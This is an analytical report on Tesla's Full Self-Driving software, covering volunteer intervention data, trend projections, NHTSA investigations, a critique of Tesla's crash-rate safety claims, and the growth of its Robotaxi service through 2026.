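| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

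Version 14.1 had an unusually high average distance between critical interventions, which the blog analysis attributes to a small sample. Tesla gave 14.1 only to early-access drivers, who logged few miles and hardly any critical interventions, so the average was bound to fall once more people used version 14. Critics of Tesla took the drop as evidence that the software had got worse.

That explanation is plausible, but two of the analysis's arguments for it are weak. The first is that the share of drives without a critical intervention "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%. The share with one rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, which matches the fall in miles. The second is that the margin of error for 14.1 is extremely wide, but the code behind the chart has an implausibly narrow range of 9,138 to 9,388 miles. If the average came from three critical interventions, for example, the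 95% range would be about 3,200 to 45,000 miles. The better evidence is that including volunteers with fewer than 50 miles triples the share of drives with a critical intervention on 14.1, from 0.2% to 0.6%. A handful of drivers produced the peak, so it is a poor baseline for measuring progress or decline.

The roughly fourfold gain from version 13.2 to 14.3 is more credible because many more people drove version 14.3. Twelve of the 17 volunteers who had at least one critical intervention on both version 13 and version 14 had better results on version 14. This comparison leaves out anyone who had no critical interventions on version 14, so it probably understates the improvement.

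Version 14.3 also got worse in one respect. Drivers disengaged it, for any reason, on more than a third of drives, twice as often as 14.2. The analysis traces this to one build, 14.3.2. Tesla had rewritten part of the underlying software in that build, and needless braking and navigation errors returned. The next build performed somewhat better. The rate of critical interventions didn't change, so drivers could have found the new version much more annoying but no more dangerous.

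### Road tests, long streaks and Tesla's own figure

In 2024 AMCI Testing, an independent car-evaluation firm, drove more than 1,000 miles in southern California on version 12.5 and had to intervene about once every 13 miles. The volunteers' figure for the same version is 273 miles, but AMCI counted every intervention, not only critical ones, and its testers were looking for faults on routes they hadn't chosen for comfort.

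Newer road tests mostly record individual drivers' impressions. In October 2025, Electrek's reviewer found that version 14 braked abruptly, sped excessively and reacted to things that weren't there. In contrast, *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes a lidar salesman from Washington whose Model 3 had gone 20,000 miles without an intervention.

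A driver's report of 20,000 miles without critical help can be accurate even if cars need it once every 1,750 miles on average. At that rate, the chance of driving 20,000 miles without any is e^(−20,000/1,750), or about 1 in 92,000. If all 1.7 million paying users drove that far, about 18 would need no critical help, by luck alone. Easy routes would produce many more such records, and drivers with long streaks are the ones who get into the news.

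In May 2026 Tesla added a counter to the car's screen that shows the miles driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. Drivers can see their own figure, but Tesla has not published one for the whole fleet. The counter may discourage interventions, because a driver who has reached 3,000 miles has a reason to delay braking.

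The former data labeller who told Reuters that Tesla's internal figure moved "like the stock market" also saw no consistent improvement in it. This account covers the period around the Austin launch in June 2025, before version 14, so it doesn't contradict the gains volunteers recorded later, but it is a reason to doubt that the improvement has been steady.

### What California required of other companies

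California's 2018 regulations required companies testing driverless technology to report each disengagement, defined as a failure of the technology or a situation in which a test driver had to take over immediately for safety, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the 2025 results for three companies.

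| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has an average about three times Waymo's, but this doesn't show that it drives three times as well. Zoox's average is based on only 20 events, so its 95% range is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, and the two companies test in different places and for different purposes. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2020) and 29,945 in 2020 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). Its 2025 average was a third lower than in 2020, although by then it was carrying passengers across whole cities without a driver. The reports cover only testing, not the commercial service, and a company's average will fall if it tests on harder streets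 or with new vehicles.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design the disengagement reports for comparing companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026. Commenters had argued that companies were spending effort on reporting routine, non-safety deactivations, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Companies must now report system failures, driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane, miles driven and, during testing, hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second,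 on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A computer can apply that rule the same way to every car, and nobody has to guess whether a crash was likely.

Tesla filed nothing for FSD (Supervised) because the reports excluded testing below Level 3. It holds California's entry-level permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, but 2025 was the sixth year in a row in which it logged no miles, and it has logged only 562 since 2016, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxi but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). So the public has no official intervention rate for Tesla, even though its customers drive far more miles in California than any of the companies that reported.

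### Projecting the trend

The volunteers' figures are still the best available basis for a projection. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* fits a straight line to the logarithm of miles per critical intervention at six points, from 128 miles on version 10 to 1,950 for version 14 as a whole in June 2026. This assumes that the distance doubles at regular intervals. Each point counts half as much as the next newer one. The fitted distance doubles every 0.97 years.

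Projecting this forward takes one formula:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current miles).

By RAND's figures, human drivers go 526,000 miles between reported crashes, 270 times the volunteers' interval of 1,950 miles. Closing that gap would take just over eight doublings, or 7.8 years, so the software would reach the human interval in 2034. The table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes at a time.

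| Assumption | Doubling time | Target in miles | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.97 years | 526,000 | 2034 |
| All six points count equally | 1.18 years | 526,000 | 2036 |
| Only the trend since May 2025 | 0.47 years | 526,000 | 2030 |
| Start from California's 345 miles | 0.97 years | 526,000 | Late 2036 |
| One critical mistake in 10 would cause a crash | 0.97 years | 52,600 | 2031 |
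| One critical mistake in 100 would cause a crash | 0.97 years | 5,260 | Late 2027 |

The third row starts from version 13.2.9, which had 395 miles per critical intervention in the blog analysis. Fortune reported that this version came out in May 2025, but the analysis dates it to mid-2024. If the later date is right, the figure grew fivefold in 13 months. Extrapolating to the whole fleet from such a short period is risky, especially because the newer version had many more users.

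The volunteers' figures also vary by place. Drivers in Texas averaged 2,524 miles between critical interventions, while drivers in California averaged 345. Florida's volunteers had driven about 13,800 miles without a critical intervention, but that is too few miles to be strong evidence that the software is safer there. Their record may only reflect easier roads and calmer drivers.

The blog analysis uses a lower target, the reliability at which, by its account, Waymo removed its safety drivers. This is estimated at 30,000 city miles per disengagement, or 48,000 miles on all roads, assuming no critical interventions on highways. Tesla is projected to reach that threshold around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033. That range is hard to reconcile with the analysis's stated uncertainty in miles, which spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, because a factor of ten in either direction equals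 more than three years of progress at its doubling rate.

A single release could also break the trend. If the 25-fold gain that Tesla advertises for version 15 applied to critical interventions, the volunteers' figure would jump to about 49,000 miles, and the baseline date would move from 2034 to 2030. That assumption is generous, because Tesla's claim is about its own set of safety scenarios.

The last two rows of the table matter most and are the hardest to check. An error that a driver prevents would not always have led to a crash. For example, stopping the car from rolling through a red light at an empty junction is a critical intervention, but usually nothing would have happened without it. The blog analysis divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical intervention and gets about 2,700 critical interventions per major crash. Because drivers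 intervened, the ratio can't show how many of those 2,700 errors would have ended in a crash without a driver watching.

Intervention counts also miss errors that nobody catches. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that an 82-year-old man died in Buena Vista, New Jersey, when a Model 3 ran a stop sign with Tesla's driver assistance engaged. If the driver never took over, a crash like that adds nothing to an intervention count, and neither does a harmless missed stop sign that the driver didn't notice.

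### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations is the best public record of specific mistakes by the system. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25012) on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars, essentially every Tesla in the United States with FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and no deaths.

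Running red lights is one of the system's two main patterns of mistakes. NHTSA had 18 complaints and a media report about it, along with six crash reports under the Standing General Order. In each of the six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of them caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem at that junction, but this is weak evidence that the software can now handle similar junctions.

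Some of the cars had stopped at the light before driving into the junction. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) takes this as a sign that the cameras detected the signal and the software made the wrong decision, but the car could also have mistaken another lane's green light for its own. Some owners also complained that the screen showed the wrong signal colour.

The other main pattern is driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports of cars that crossed double yellow lines, turned into opposing lanes or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs. Fewer cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

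Because FSD is a Level 2 system, NHTSA's main question is whether the driver had a fair chance to stop the mistake. Suppose the crossing traffic begins 6 metres beyond the stop line and the car accelerates from the line at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard stops the car after about 3 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds, perhaps because the car was stationary and seemed safe, stops it after about 8 metres, in the path of the crossing traffic. Some drivers in the lane-change cases told NHTSA that they had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

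By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and whether Tesla thought an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked how many miles customers had driven each month with FSD engaged. Eighty reports from 2.88 million cars could mean that violations are rare or that few drivers report them.

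Tesla asked for more time, saying it had to review about 8,313 records by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February 2026, according to Sina. The records are possible matches, not confirmed violations, but there are a hundred times as many of them as public reports. As of 2 September 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not asked for a recall.

### Trains, school buses and speeding

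Railway crossings have remained a problem on recent software. In August 2026 the car journalist Lei Xing posted a video of a Tesla on version 14.3.7 approaching a crossing at 9 mph while the lights flashed and a train sounded its horn. The car slowed, then tried to cross as the train arrived, and he braked. It was at least the third such case Electrek had documented that year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). In Pennsylvania in June 2025, a Tesla on FSD drove onto the tracks, and a freight train hit it minutes after the people inside had got out, Sina reports.

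Failures at railroad crossings hardly affect the average rate of critical interventions. If a driver meets an approaching train once every 5,000 miles and the software fails one time in 20, crossings would add one critical intervention per 100,000 miles. That would be less than 2% of all critical interventions on version 14.3, though each failure could kill everyone in the car.

The former labellers who spoke to Reuters also regularly saw cars fail to pull over for emergency vehicles or leave motorcyclists too little space. Some clips showed cars that didn't brake on freeway off-ramps, including one that hit a concrete wall. One car drove into a construction zone and nearly struck workers. Three people recalled cars hitting animals without braking. Two had seen clips of Teslas failing to stop for school buses with their stop signs out and lights flashing. The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns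 on the safety of technology, showed similar failures in its Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024.

Reuters did not see the videos, but owners have complained about several of the same categories of mistake and posted videos of them online, so the labellers are unlikely to have invented them. NHTSA is separately investigating crashes in glare and fog, which are another category.

Five of the former employees said speeding was common in the clips, but engineers and managers treated it as a low priority. One said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another saw a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 92 metres from 60 mph. A driver who chose the faster mode is unlikely to intervene when the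 car speeds, so the volunteers' figures miss much of this speeding. Robotaxi passengers cannot control the car's speed. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is reviewing a petition that accuses those cars of speeding in active school zones.

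## Tesla's claim that its system is seven times safer than a human driver

Tesla publishes how often its customers crash, but not how often they intervene. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart that read "85% less crashes", or about seven times fewer. Both figures compare Teslas under a supervising driver with the average American vehicle, and most of the advantage comes from that choice of comparison. Compared with other Teslas on similar roads, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about two, and differences between cars, drivers and conditions may explain part of that.

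### What Tesla counts

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as the device that tightens a seat belt. It calls a collision minor if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off any of these restraints. The cars report these events automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of who was at fault. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

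In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of North American driving with FSD, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). That is one every 5.1 million miles, compared with an American average of one every 699,000 miles. The ratio is 7.3, which is where "seven times safer" comes from. The table shows Tesla's February 2026 update, as reported by Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* and Internet Info Agency (2026).

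| Driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | Against the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 830 | About 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 8.0 times |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | About 35 billion | 2.18 million | 3.3 times |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 1.3 times |
| All US vehicles | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 1 |

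Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, assist a person who is driving. By July, FSD had reached 5.5 million miles per major collision, compared with 2.2 million for manual driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Motorhead reports that by November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions for FSD than for human drivers.

Teslas in the second row beat the national average by a factor of 3.3 with FSD off. The eightfold advantage is 3.3 times 2.4, so FSD could have contributed at most a factor of 2.4. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has claimed a factor of two over manual driving, according to BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*.

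### Airbags against tow trucks

Tesla calculates the American average by dividing the total miles that vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in crashes nationwide, estimated from a federal sample. The sample covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many such crashes are too mild to fire an airbag. A car that drove away also counts if the other car was towed, whereas a Tesla counts only if its own restraints fired.

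Reuters examined this method in May 2026 and had Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redo the comparison. The federal data also record whether airbags deployed, so he could use airbag crashes on both sides. The factor in Tesla's earlier claim, which pooled FSD with Autopilot, fell from ten to about three. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculation and agreed. Tesla's newer claim leaves out Autopilot but keeps the tow-away baseline, so the same correction should apply and would cut February's factor of eight to about 2.4.

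Tesla argues that the sample is the best match available. Another federal database consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and a third covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, so the true American crash rate is higher than the official one. But people are more likely to report a crash when a tow truck has come or an airbag has fired. Neither argument explains why Tesla did not use the airbag records in the same database.

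The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions has the same weakness. The government has no matching count of minor collisions, so Tesla estimated one by multiplying the American rate of major collisions by about three, the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. The tow-away error therefore also affects the minor-collision estimate. Tesla also used the pattern in its own fleet to divide the American average between highways and other roads.

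### New cars against old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Most carmakers have added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring in the years between. A new car of almost any make should therefore crash less than the average one, and ten of the researchers Reuters consulted said ignoring vehicle age skews the result.

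In Tesla's own table, manually driven cars with active safety features go 2.5 times as far between major collisions as those without. The features probably don't account for all of that. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the cars without them are models from before 2014, not new Teslas with the features switched off. He argues that the useful comparison is between FSD on and FSD off in similar cars. On Tesla's highway figures of November 2025, that comparison gave a factor of 1.8 instead of the advertised 5.9.

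Comparing Teslas with Teslas also removes the tow-away problem, because the same sensors and definitions apply to both groups, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of vehicle age. In the tables that Tesla prepared for European regulators, the FSD group consists only of cars with the newer AI4 computer, while the manual group includes older cars. If AI4 cars crash 20% less than the rest of the fleet when driven manually, a measured factor of 2.0 would shrink to 1.6. Tesla could check this by comparing AI4 cars with FSD on and off.

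### Crashes outside the five seconds

NHTSA's crash-reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was active within 30 seconds of impact, but Tesla's safety statistics attribute a crash to the system only if it was active within five. Tesla says that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. At 65 mph a car covers 145 metres in that time, enough for most emergency takeovers. But if the software drifted onto the shoulder and the driver pulled the car back, overcorrected and hit a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla's statistics would count that as a crash under manual driving.

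In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised the five-second window and Tesla's reliance on data that the cars send automatically (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If a crash destroys the transmitter, Tesla may receive nothing, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes where Tesla says this happened. The worst crashes are therefore the most likely to be missing from its data, and Tesla's report does not count deaths separately. Crashes under manual driving can go missing in the same way, so the lost data distorts the comparison with the national average more than the comparison between Teslas.

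The five-second window probably can't explain the whole difference in crash rates between FSD and manual driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of tables for European regulators, lists 382 major collisions with FSD in North America from January to October 2025. At the rates of manually driven Teslas on the same types of road, there would have been about 750. For the window to explain the whole difference, Tesla would have to have counted about 350 FSD crashes as manual ones, nearly as many as it attributed to FSD.

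NHTSA's crash reports are a partial check on Tesla's figures. Motorhead finds 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in January to September 2026, and the newsletter's growth rates imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. Tesla's tables list 322 major collisions for those months of 2025, counting only FSD on AI4 cars. NHTSA's total should be much larger than Tesla's because it also covers Autopilot, older computers and a longer window before the crash. Tesla's count includes Canada and crashes that fired only a seat-belt device, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Tesla may also not have reported every crash it should have. NHTSA has been examining the company's late reports since August 2025.

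### How highway miles flatter a system

Cars crash much less often per mile on highways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. A system that people use mostly on highways will look safer than manual driving even if it makes no difference on any road.

Suppose a car has 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.8 on other roads, whether a person or the software drives. The table gives the number of major collisions in 100 million miles for three mixes of highway and other roads.

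| Share of miles on highways | Highway collisions | Other collisions | Total | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (manual driving) | 9 | 44 | 53 | None |
| 65% (a system for all roads) | 13 | 28 | 41 | 1.3 times |
| 95% (a system for highways) | 19 | 4 | 23 | 2.3 times |

The 95% row resembles Autopilot, and shows why including Autopilot made Tesla's older claim look better. The 65% row is close to FSD, since 63% of the FSD miles in Tesla's tables were on highways, compared with 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The tables separate four types of road, so readers can remove the effect of this difference in highway driving. An arterial is a main road for through traffic, a collector is a busier street within a town, and a local road is one that people use only to reach an address.

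| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | FSD advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 times |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 times |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 times |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 times |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 times |

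FSD has the lower collision rate on every type of road, so the mix of roads explains only part of its advantage. If manually driven Teslas had covered as many miles on each type of road as FSD did, they would have had the 750 collisions mentioned above, compared with FSD's 382. This lowers FSD's advantage from a factor of 2.5 to 2.0.

Roads of the same type can differ in risk. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access have 6.5 times the death rate of the state's turnpike. Tesla counts only limited-access roads as highways in its tables, which deals with the largest of these differences, but a quiet suburban arterial and a crowded one in a city centre still fall into the same class.

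### Drivers choose when to switch it on

Drivers also choose when to use driver assistance. According to Reuters, research has found that people often avoid it in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe to them. Any crashes on those harder miles then count as manual-driving crashes.

In a hypothetical 100 million miles on one type of road, 80 million are driven in easy conditions, with 0.4 collisions per million miles, and 20 million in hard conditions, with 2.0. The system is exactly as safe as a human driver in both, but owners use it for half of the easy miles and a quarter of the hard ones. It then has 26 collisions in 45 million miles, while manual driving has 46 in 55 million, so the system appears 1.4 times as safe. If owners' choices skewed Tesla's figures by the same amount, correcting for them would cut the factor of 2.0 to about 1.4.

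Nobody outside Tesla knows how strong the effect is, and some drivers' choices could make the system look worse than it is. Koopman describes anecdotal evidence that drunk drivers use FSD to get home. Tired drivers may also switch it on late at night. Those miles are more dangerous than average, so they would count against the system.

Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently separate its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It describes the results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". That description is more careful than those its executives have given investors, and than the claim on its safety page that the benefit is "clear and undeniable".

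### Tesla's defence and the European figures

Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters in May, or to requests for comment on the senators' letter. Its best answer is the data it has published since. In November 2025 it removed Autopilot from the calculation, separated highways from other roads, and set out definitions that outsiders can criticise. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, described the revised data as the most detailed look yet at the software's safety. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Autopilot, thought the figures looked fairly good on the surface but put little faith in them because of Tesla's past deceptions.

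The European tables go further than the safety page. Tesla says it spent several months with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, checking which mode each crash belonged to and removing duplicates. Such checks make the counts more trustworthy, but they don't correct for who used the system or when.

The change over time also favours Tesla. On urban collectors, major collisions with FSD fell from 0.672 per million miles in 2024 to 0.383 in 2025, a 43% drop that is too large to be chance. The rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features fell only 2%. Better software is the simplest explanation, though drivers' habits could also have changed as FSD mileage grew 4.5-fold. On highways, the FSD rate rose 17%, which could be chance.

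Tesla put the tables on its website on 1 September 2026, along with figures from customers in the five European countries that then allowed FSD. Across 102 million kilometres between April and August, Tesla counted 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* (Reuters) reports the collision counts, and *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the distances.

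| Road | FSD collisions | FSD distance | Manual collisions | Manual distance | FSD advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km | 5.2 times |
| Other | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km | 2.8 times |
| All | 12 | 102.1 million km | 627 | 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 times |

This comparison does not use the tow-away baseline that Tesla had earlier shown to European regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). FSD again drove a larger share of its distance on highways than manual drivers did. At the manual collision rates for each road type, FSD's kilometres would have produced about 40 collisions, so its collision rate at an equal road mix is about 3.4 times lower.

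Twelve collisions are too few for a precise figure. If only chance affected the count, the 95% range for the true number would be about 6 to 21, and the advantage could be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.5. Tesla's announced figures have also changed. In June it claimed 3.5 times fewer collisions in the Netherlands, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026). In July the figure for all five countries was 5.2, with no collisions on highways. It fell to 4.1 after three highway collisions. The European result is consistent with the American factor of about two, and may be somewhat better.

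Tesla also reports that its own test drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision "due to" the system. At North American rates for manual driving, a Tesla would have about 0.4 major collisions and 1.2 minor ones over that distance. Even without the training Tesla's testers have, ordinary drivers would cover it without a collision about one time in five.

### A person and a machine together

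Even with better adjustments for roads, cars and conditions, these figures would still come from supervised driving. Ten of the researchers who spoke to Reuters objected that Tesla compares average drivers using FSD with average drivers without it, while its executives describe the result as a comparison between the technology and people.

Suppose the software alone would have a major collision once every *M* miles, and the supervising driver prevents a share *s* of those collisions. Ignoring crashes that the driver causes, the software and driver together will have a major collision once every *M*/(1 − *s*) miles. Very different combinations of *M* and *s* would produce Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles.

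| Miles between major collisions, software alone | Share the driver must prevent | Miles between major collisions, together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 5.3 million |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 5.3 million |
| 1 million | 81% | 5.3 million |
| 2.2 million (a manually driven Tesla) | 58% | 5.3 million |

Without a driver, the system in the top row would crash about 220 times as often as a person driving a Tesla, while the system in the bottom row would crash as often as that person. Tesla's safety page would show the same number for both. The volunteers' figure for version 14.3, a critical intervention every 1,750 miles, suggests that the version is closer to the top row. If one in 50 of those interventions prevented a major collision, which is a guess, the software alone would have a major collision every 87,500 miles.

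The record of supervised driving can still show whether a Tesla owner is safer with the system on. A twofold improvement in safety, if it held up, would be a large benefit and would justify selling FSD as an aid to attentive drivers. Waymo's crash statistics, by contrast, describe a system without a supervising driver, and the company compares them with those of human drivers in the same cities.

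### Data that would settle it

The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose the miles their cars drive, the number of cars, the severity of each crash, the type of road, the conditions, and the data behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of non-crash incidents, such as traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early-warning tool for defects, not a way to compare companies. The agency said in June that it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). When Reuters asked about Tesla's claims, NHTSA referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

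Even high crash counts are hard to interpret without knowing the miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal. But use of the software was also growing. Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles, but city streets make up a growing share of those miles, which alone would raise the overall crash rate.

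Better mileage data would not correct for drivers choosing when to use the system, but a randomised trial would. Tesla could pick a million owners, offer free FSD to a random half, and count every major collision in both groups. Because collisions would count whether or not the system was on, the five-second window would no longer matter. If each owner drove 1,000 miles a month, each group would drive a billion miles in two months and, at the manual rate, have about 500 major collisions. If FSD halves the rate and owners use it for a third of their miles, the group with the offer would have about 417. The difference of 83 is nearly three times the variation to expect from chance.

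Independent evidence is much weaker than Tesla's claim. Koopman cites IIHS insurance records in which Tesla's results for injury and medical claims are unimpressive. But those records combine driving with and without FSD, and he estimates that by November 2025, Teslas with the feature had averaged only about 2,200 miles each on FSD over their whole lives. The records are therefore much better evidence about Teslas and their owners than about FSD. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison could find FSD either more or less dangerous than manual driving.

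None of these methods would measure the safety of the software alone. To do that, Tesla could replay each critical intervention in its simulator and estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over, although the estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacted. Alternatively, it could count crashes in cars without a human supervisor, which it can so far do only with its Robotaxis on mapped streets.

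## Tesla's Robotaxi service since June 2025

Only crashes of robotaxis with no supervisor on board can show how Tesla's software drives alone, and even those cars get help from remote staff. Tesla opened the service in Austin in late June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. By mid-October 2026, robotaxis with no supervisor on board had driven about 3.1 million miles. Their reported crash rate is higher than most estimates for human drivers, but nearly all the crashes are minor, and the distance is still too short for a firm comparison of serious ones.

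### From ten cars in Austin to eight cities

A month after the launch, Fortune reported that the service had about ten cars and had driven no unsupervised miles. In July 2025, Musk predicted that it would reach half of the American population by the end of the year, according to Reuters. By late October, the cars had driven 250,000 miles in Austin, all with a safety monitor on board, according to Electrek.

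According to Motorhead, Tesla first removed monitors on 22 January 2026. That month Musk said Tesla had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area and that he expected the number to double every month. Reuters called the figure of 500 false. Nearly a year after the launch, Austin officials put the number in their city at about 50. The Bay Area cars all have human drivers, as the service's state permit requires.

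Tesla added Dallas and Houston in April. In the first week of June it announced that riders could get a car without a monitor throughout its Austin zone, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision*. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reported that unsupervised rides had reached six metropolitan areas by 22 July. An Associated Press story on PBS put the number at seven, probably because it included the Bay Area.

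Customers had paid for 2.5 million miles by July 2026, according to The Standard, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that only 380,000 miles had been unsupervised. Unsupervised driving therefore made up at most about 15% of the paid miles. Tesla gave no new targets for expansion on its July earnings call, and its shares fell 13% the next day, CTV News reported. When asked, executives said that reliability was limiting the expansion, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese summary.

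Growth then sped up. By 20 August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The table combines Tesla's announcements as reported by Electrek, Motorhead, DoNews (2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*) and Kothari (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). DoNews, a Chinese news site, generated its brief item with AI.

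| Date in 2026 | Total miles with no monitor on board | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | 250,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million, if all were driverless | 1.1 million |

The last row is uncertain because Tesla called those miles "autonomous", and Kothari could not establish whether they include supervised driving. The Chinese outlet 财闻 describes them as driverless. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without monitors in the week to 18 October, so reaching 10 million by 2 December would have required growth of about 18% a week. The fleet would then be driving about 1.6 million miles a week, or roughly 180 miles a day for each of 1,300 cars. A taxi can drive that far, so 财闻's description is plausible.

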